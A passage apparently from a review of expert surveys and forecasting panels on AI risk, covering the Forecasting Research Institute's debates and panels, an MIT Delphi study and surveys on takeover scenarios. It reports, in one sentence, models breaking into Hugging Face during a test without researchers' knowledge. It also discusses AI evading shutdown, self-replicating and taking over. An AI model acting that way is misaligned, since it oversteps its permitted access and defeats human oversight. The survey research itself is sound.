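Experts who thought the scenarios more likely did not rate them as clearly riskier (a correlation of 0.14, which could be chance). Scenarios that experts considered more likely also did not receive higher risk ratings on average (a correlation of 0.04).

But this result combines scenarios people fear with scenarios they want. A helpful assistant and better health are rated likely and safe, which cancels out the scenarios rated likely and dangerous. Among the 16 scenarios with an overall value of −40 or lower, those rated more likely also tend to be rated riskier, with a correlation of 0.82 between the published averages for likelihood and risk.

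Experts rated most everyday harms, such as biased treatment, surveillance and criminal misuse, as likely and risky. They rated the catastrophes as unlikely and only moderately risky. They even rated AI that destroys humanity as less of a personal risk than AI that decides on hiring and firing (56.3), although dying is worse than losing a job. Many evidently considered how unlikely they thought an event was, as well as how bad it would be, when they rated its risk.

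This may help explain why so few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry in the UCL survey, even though many researchers give it a 10% chance when asked. People's feelings about the risk of a bad outcome seem to depend more on how certain it is than on how extreme it is. The ten-year limit matters too, because someone may think extinction is very unlikely by the mid-2030s but quite possible by 2100.

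A six-point scale also can't show that one outcome is millions of times worse than another. Criminal misuse got a slightly worse overall value than the destruction of humanity.

Brauner and colleagues didn't sort the experts into groups, and the study's design makes it hard to do so with their public data. Only about five people would have rated both "destroys humanity" and "prefers certain groups of people", too few to usefully check whether concern about one reduces concern about the other. An analyst could get larger numbers by combining several catastrophes and several everyday harms. But because each expert rated a random selection of scenarios, one who happened to receive many unpleasant scenarios would still look more worried than a colleague with the same opinions.

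### What separates the respondents

None of the three studies finds two camps divided by time. Bao's scientists differ in how much harm they expect from AI and, almost independently, in how much good. Field's respondents differ mainly over what advanced AI will be like, particularly whether people will be able to control it. That disagreement concerns the kind of system covered by the capabilities dimension, but it isn't about dates, since someone could expect AGI within three years and be confident that it will remain a tool.

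The statement in Field's survey that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about comes closest to dividing experts by time horizon. Safety researchers rejected it, while academics were split. Field reports that answers to it correlated strongly with several other beliefs. But the statement combines a forecast with a priority, so someone who thinks AGI is a century off but wants to prepare now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year.

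At least 19% of his respondents agreed with that statement and also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some may have agreed with whatever they read. Others may expect catastrophes from AI that falls well short of AGI. One respondent wrote that catastrophic risk comes from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons. Neither label fits that person, who raises the near-term camp's subjects but shares the long-term camp's interest in extreme outcomes.

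Nobody in these studies answered detailed questions about both near-term and long-term concerns. A single short survey could ask the same few hundred researchers about Bao's four risks and Field's nine statements, which would test the division far better than either survey could alone.

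## Forecasting panels and structured debates between sceptics and the concerned

Surveys rarely show why experts disagree about AI, because respondents never have to answer one another. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe and 11 who feared it would. They debated the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the danger this century was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Yet both groups expected very capable AI before 2100 and gave similar odds of serious harm over the next thousand years.

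### The 2022 tournament

The institute had seen the same disagreement a year earlier in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in several fields and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

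Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the gap over AI may therefore come from experts' general tendency to expect disaster, but that gap was much wider than the gaps for the other two risks.

Four months of discussion changed little. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of risk would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. That may be right, but someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would make the same pattern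 of forecasts without any bias.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

For the 2023 debate, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the other side, the team wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates, and a wider search added AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

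The concerned group belongs to the long-term camp, but the sceptics don't represent the near-term camp. The team chose the sceptics for their forecasts, not for any work on bias, privacy or other present harms, so the study compares two opinions about catastrophe.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Participants then argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

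The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out futures in which humanity survives under AI control.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
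|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the risk more seriously than these three had expected. So the sceptics' arguments probably persuaded people even less than the medians suggest.

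The gap between the groups can't count as evidence that experts form two clusters, because the team chose participants who disagreed and passed over people in the middle. Even so, the final forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were close, at 2% and 2.4%. The sceptics' highest final forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than the one between the two groups' medians.

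### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their results around four hypotheses. One was that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested this, noting that many superforecasters had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk before.

At the end of the project, the team asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed nearly the same points to them. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group believed alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition makes developers careless.

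Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the hypothesis. They acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the other group. Still, the disagreement is hard to attribute to simple ignorance after 80 hours of work. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of researchers who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

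When the sceptics summarised the case for concern, they often said that extremely dangerous possibilities call for caution even if they are unlikely, a point the concerned group seldom made. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. These sceptics think the danger is much smaller than the concerned group does, but the two sides might well agree about how much priority it deserves.

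### The search for questions that would change minds

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what happens by then should bring their views closer together. To test this, participants and organisers listed about 250 possible "cruxes", or questions whose answers might change someone's mind. Everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on another four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

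The best question for reducing the disagreement was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants had to say whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled test.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael, gave the following forecasts of existential catastrophe.

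| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Averaging their odds gives a combined chance of about 22%, so the expected gap is:

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 points

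That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points. It comes entirely from cases where the answer is no and Yael becomes less worried. If the answer were yes, the two would disagree more.

A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned group's median would still be 25%. So the groups disagree about how dangerous such a system would be, as well as about whether one will soon exist.

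This result doesn't show that events before 2030 will settle only 5% of the dispute, because the team asked about one question at a time and several surprising answers together might have a much larger effect. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The METR question is ambiguous, too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown could just mean renting backup copies from several cloud companies, or whether the system would have to break into secure computing centres.

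The groups' forecasts for 2030 differed greatly on some subjects and hardly at all on others:

| Median chance of a "yes" by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Question about AI coding | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 20% | 10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% |
| US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% |

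The sceptics expected at least as much progress as the concerned group in coding and mathematics, but much less in robotics, where their median was 5% against 20%. They also thought it much less likely that AI would develop dangerous abilities or that the US government would require tests. But their median was higher on a separate question about AI regulation, at 50% against 36%. Some familiar topics were irrelevant to both groups. For example, learning whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 would not change the forecast of the median person in either group.

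Each group said it would learn most from a change of mind among people it already agreed with. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts.

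This could be deference to friends and colleagues. Rosenberg et al. think it more likely that people trust the reasoning of certain others and expect them to change their minds only for good reasons. Either way, the two groups rely on different authorities, which helps explain how disagreement between communities could persist even when both see the same evidence.

### Agreement over a thousand years

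The team's third hypothesis was that the groups had different long-term expectations. At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a wider range of harms over a much longer period. "Serious harm" in the table means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or lowers average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
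| Serious harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Serious harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Serious harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No serious harm by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics gave serious harm a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% because each is a separate median.)

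The two groups agreed on a question that covered both more kinds of harm and a longer period. The concerned group's final forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics'. For serious harm of any listed kind by 2100, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, including more kinds of harm widened the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period then narrowed it to 10. Whether the sceptics were objecting mainly to extinction or mainly to the date therefore depends on whether one measures disagreement as a ratio or in percentage points.

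The forecasts for particular harms support the view that extinction matters most. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, against 0.02% for the median sceptic. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned participants, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being.

These answers don't fit the labels "near-term" and "long-term". The concerned group, which most people would call long-term, expected nearly all of the harm within this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. A survey that covered only AI's capabilities would therefore find no division.

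Sceptics gave different reasons why AI might be able to do almost all cognitive work by 2100 but not displace humans until 2450. Some argued that a few important tasks would remain difficult, as they have for self-driving cars, and that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to gain power. Others expected people to keep control of AI or hold it back. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some sceptics thought AI would remain a tool, a belief that also divided respondents in Field's survey.

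The 2450 figure is fragile, though, partly because three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". A reader commenting on the institute's summary also asked whether the question covered people who willingly follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems or gradually merge with them. Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad, so a forecast of it isn't necessarily a forecast of harm.

The groups still differed in important ways in their views of AI capabilities, as their forecasts of economic growth show. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest probability from any sceptic (11.2%) was below the lowest from any concerned participant (15%). Few results in this debate come closer to showing two separate clusters, though again the team had selected the groups for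 disagreeing about AI.

Yet participants within each group disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign, even though they agreed on the overall danger. Five participants in each group thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Six of the concerned and two of the sceptics thought it would make one less likely, mainly because it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI. The other four sceptics saw no effect.

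### Trust in theoretical arguments

The last hypothesis was that the dispute comes from deeper differences in how people think about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid end of humanity would be very surprising. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

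The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One crux was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. Both groups gave this a 5% chance by 2030. If it happened, the median concerned participant's forecast of existential catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

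This is the closest match in the study to Prunkl and Whittlestone's certainty dimension, but it concerns what people believe on the basis of speculative arguments, while their dimension concerns whether people want to work on speculative problems. A sceptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning could still want someone to study the danger because the stakes are high.

### A larger panel

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent a field. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks new questions every month. It began with more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

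The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

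Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s, based on a rough interpolation from their other answers. That is later than the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, but the definitions differ.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article from September 2026, gives the median answers from late spring:

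| AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts but put the risk of catastrophe about half as high. In the 2023 debate, too, the two sides had similar expectations of powerful AI but very different expectations of harm. The gap was far larger in that debate, whose participants had been selected for disagreeing. The experts and superforecasters each placed about two-fifths of the century's risk before 2050.

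Insider.gr adds that both groups roughly doubled their estimates when the institute asked them to assume rapid progress in AI. The gap between them therefore stayed about as large proportionally, whereas assuming the same pace should have narrowed it if it existed because one group expected faster progress. The groups apparently disagree more about how well people would cope with advanced AI, or how easily it could kill so many, than about when it will arrive.

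The superforecasters' 2.4% is close to the 2.13% from the 2022 tournament, despite four years of fast progress. The experts' figure of 5% is well below the tournament's 12%, but the institute recruited the two sets of experts differently, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

These forecasts also came before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers' knowledge. The incident doesn't meet the conditions of the 2023 METR question, since it didn't establish that AI can replicate and evade shutdown. But it is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics had said might change their minds, so the spring figures may already be out of date.

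In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% held both views. As in AI Impacts' surveys, experts can be hopeful about AI as a whole and still worry about a particular harm.

### Professions and the spread within them

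Policy researchers are the largest professional group on the panel, with 119 members at launch, compared with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. They include staff from both AI Now and GovAI (the Oxford centre's successor), which Prunkl and Whittlestone's plot placed in different regions. Because the policy group mixes the near-term and long-term camps, we can't use its average to see how they differ.

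Profession was a poor predictor of forecasts of AI progress. In the panel's first three waves, the institute compared every pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real, but the institute found no systematic pattern.

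The spread among experts as a whole was much larger. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The top quarter forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up 50% of new drug sales in 2040, and the bottom quarter forecast 10%.

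So whether someone studies policy or computer science is a weak predictor of how fast they expect AI to advance. The professions may still differ, because with about 70 people in a group, such tests often miss differences smaller than half the ordinary spread of answers. The comparisons also covered only progress and adoption, so policy researchers could still rate the danger of AI differently from economists who expect the same progress.

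### A misread question and overtaken forecasts

One of the panel's most quoted results needed a correction. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

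Readers objected that the experts had answered a different question. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress and one who is 99% sure of it would both write 30%, so the figure doesn't show how confident either is. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still write 10% for the rapid scenario, because some colleagues always disagree. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

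The AGI question also refers to the panel's future opinion, but it avoids this problem because forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree. Their answers still depend partly on how they expect their colleagues to interpret the definition.

AI has progressed faster than some of the institute's forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

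Even in the 2026 wave, AI soon came close to the level the panel had forecast. The panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

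These mistaken forecasts all underestimated capabilities, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel's median dates. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people who agree about capabilities still disagree about harm. Most of the questions from the 2023 debate will have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much more we should then trust the forecasts for 2100 from the group with the better short-term record. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers predictions of up to two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to predictions many decades ahead.

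## Surveys of policy and governance experts

A Delphi study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives more detailed evidence about people who advise on AI policy than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from research, policy, industry and civil society from September to November 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before.

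### Three rounds and a five-point scale

The 24 risks come from a database that MIT researchers compiled from 74 earlier lists. They range from discrimination and toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Participants rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, which averaged about eight per person. As a result, 163 people were qualified to rate AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

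For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues described each level with examples from ten areas, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
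| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts gave ratings for two scenarios: "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", where companies and governments make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In October and again in November, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and other participants' comments, and could change their answers.

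### Catastrophe within five years

| Average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

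Two other risks, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), stayed above 10% with mitigations. These and the first three risks in the table include subjects from both camps. Inequality is a standard near-term subject, the environmental item covers things like data centres' energy use, and AI that deceives people or copies itself is a standard long-term subject.

A catastrophe by 2030 fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label. It is extreme and uncertain, like the long-term camp's concerns, but it would happen within five years, and some of the harms on the list do not require more advanced AI than today's. Prominent scientists have since issued similar warnings. The co-chair of a United Nations panel, for instance, told UN News (2026) that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. However, Saeri and colleagues set the five-year horizon themselves, so the experts'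 answers show that they believe extreme harm could come soon, but not that they would rather work on the next five years than on the next fifty.

The experts also held largely the same groups responsible for addressing near-term and long-term risks. For nearly every risk, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable.

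### Two camps could produce the same list

People rated only the risks they knew about, so different groups produced the figures for different risks. If near-term specialists thought only inequality and environmental harm were serious, and long-term specialists thought only dangerous capabilities were, the study would still have listed all three. A list that includes both near-term and long-term risks is therefore not evidence that individual experts consider both kinds serious.

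Because each participant rated about eight risks, many probably rated both near-term and long-term ones. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could check whether people who gave high ratings to discrimination gave low ones to AI with its own goals. The result would apply only to people who claimed to know about both risks, and they may be the least likely to belong firmly to either camp.

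In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking about 18 risks regardless of respondents' speciality, but their experts were not policy specialists. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors from three machine-learning conferences, and 118 completed the survey. Respondents judged separately how likely each risk was and how much damage it would do. On average, they considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging.

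Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policies should balance all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". That conclusion goes too far, because two opposed camps can still produce balanced averages. They also found that experts who rated one catastrophic risk as likely tended to rate others as likely too. But they highlighted only positive correlations between ratings, those above 0.5, and two opposed camps would produce negative ones.

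### What counts as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. It is on the same level of the severity scale as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial with six experts, because estimates suggested that some current harms already exceeded the original figure.

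One participant wrote that the annual cost of discriminatory AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion. At that rate, losses would reach the higher figure, $100 billion, in five years. If experts added up losses over the whole period, biased hiring and lending could therefore count as a catastrophe without a sudden disaster or any deaths.

Someone who gives environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the top level may therefore be thinking of an expensive problem, while someone who gives weapons the same chance may be thinking of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples within a level may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

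The low threshold also explains why these estimates are so much higher than those from forecasting panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, by 2030. That death toll is hundreds of times the MIT study's threshold, and the forecasting question doesn't count financial losses. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the MIT study and almost no chance of extinction. The MIT study therefore provides little evidence about the very largest harms that set the long-term camp apart on the extremity dimension.

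The phrase "experts judged" can also mislead, because the published percentages are averages. If nine people out of ten give a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gives it 82%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on the top level. The averages are also imprecise. The estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the count of 18 risks above 10% could easily have been a little higher or lower. The 12% for environmental harm is not much different from the 9% for AI that pursues its own goals.

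Taken together, the estimates seem too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and they never asked for a combined estimate. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be about 22%, the estimate for the most likely risk. But if they overlap only partly, the answers imply that a catastrophe is quite likely, and it isn't clear how many participants would agree with that if asked directly.

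### Scattered top concerns

Everyone on the panel, whatever their speciality, could answer one question about all 24 risks. It asked for the three that most concerned them over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8%
- power centralisation: 23.5%
- disinformation and influence: 22.1%
- loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities: 21.6%

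If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of answers. The most popular choice appeared in only about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out. Two large camps with settled priorities should have produced more concentrated answers, unless each camp was divided over what to put first. Ruling that out would require checking which risks the same people chose together.

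Experts' top concerns also didn't always match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Some experts may have chosen it because they see it every day, or because it causes harm that the severity scale doesn't measure well.

The panel is too small to compare professions reliably. Of the 227 participants whose employers Saeri and colleagues classify, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Only 12 worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies. In a group of 12, one changed answer moves a percentage by about eight points.

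### Recruitment and feedback

Saeri and colleagues looked for people who knew about harms from AI through at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications. This excludes most researchers who think AI is harmless, since few of them would make a career of studying its harms. The estimates describe what specialists in AI risk believe, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteered may be more worried than other experts.

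Of the 826 people invited directly or through other participants' recommendations, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. The remaining 40% or so of the panel must have come through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. About four-fifths of the participants were from Europe or North America. The participants included Stephen Cave, who had criticised the division in 2019. Results from a panel that attracts people with broad interests may understate the division among everyone else.

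The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and the trade publication IDM reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the data or the analysis. Two people out of 272 could have changed the averages only slightly.

Feedback between rounds could have made the experts look more united than they were. Someone who sees that most others chose a lower number may move towards it out of modesty, without having heard a better argument. Also, 58 participants didn't complete all three rounds. If people with unusual opinions were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would be more alike even if nobody changed their mind.

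Conformity matters less for the headline percentages. When answers move towards an average from both sides, the average stays the same. A few very high estimates probably raised the average here, so conformity would, if anything, have lowered it. The survey software also filled in each person's previous answers, which made them easy to keep. Months of argument had little effect on participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, so a few charts and comments probably didn't change many people's answers very much.

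In their comments, participants still disagreed on at least one familiar question, whether AI is a tool or an agent. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, some expected sophisticated attacks on infrastructure by 2030. Others thought that AI has no goals of its own, and one of them attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Field's respondents were divided over the same question.

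### Disagreement within the long-term camp

Researchers who agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe disagree about how. In August 2020, an online survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of five scenarios:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
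- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause people to lose control for good.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- People fight a war that AI has made more likely or more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for anything else was 20%. Individual answers were much less even. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Estimates for different scenarios were only weakly correlated, so the researchers surveyed didn't divide into clear schools of thought.

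The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems escape people's control or pursue the wrong goals. The other half covers war, misuse and possibilities that the survey didn't describe. 69% said they considered the *Superintelligence* scenario less likely than when they entered the field. Critics who identify the long-term camp with that one scenario are therefore describing a view that many of its researchers had moved away from by 2020.

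People who work on long-term AI risk also disagree about how large it is. A survey in May 2021 went to about 117 of them. It asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely this was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers from the 44 who replied were 20% and 30%, but one person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%.

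Another respondent put the risk from too little research at 20% and the risk from AI that doesn't do what people intended at 90%, explaining that technical research is necessary but far from enough. Someone who also answered 90% for the second risk but believed that research could solve the problem would have different priorities.

The divide between the camps could still be real despite these disagreements, because people can argue about how AI would cause a catastrophe and still agree that preventing one comes first. Both surveys are also small and predate ChatGPT, and many of the respondents probably knew one another.

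### Officials and international polls

There is little evidence about the views of people who make or administer policy. The most relevant survey is a poll for a United Nations advisory body, reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 people from 68 countries rated their concern that various harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. About three-quarters had expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, but only about 60 worked in the public sector. The organisers built the invitation list from their own contacts and then added people from under-represented regions.

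| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| AI systems taking unintended autonomous actions | 42% |

The last row, which includes loss of control over AI agents, is the closest to the long-term camp's usual subject. It ranked near the bottom, but the 18-month limit would have discouraged anyone who expects that danger later from expressing concern. At least 20% of respondents must have been concerned about both autonomous actions and disinformation. That is nearly half of those concerned about autonomous actions. The minimum overlap between autonomous actions and discrimination is only 9%, so we can infer little from it.

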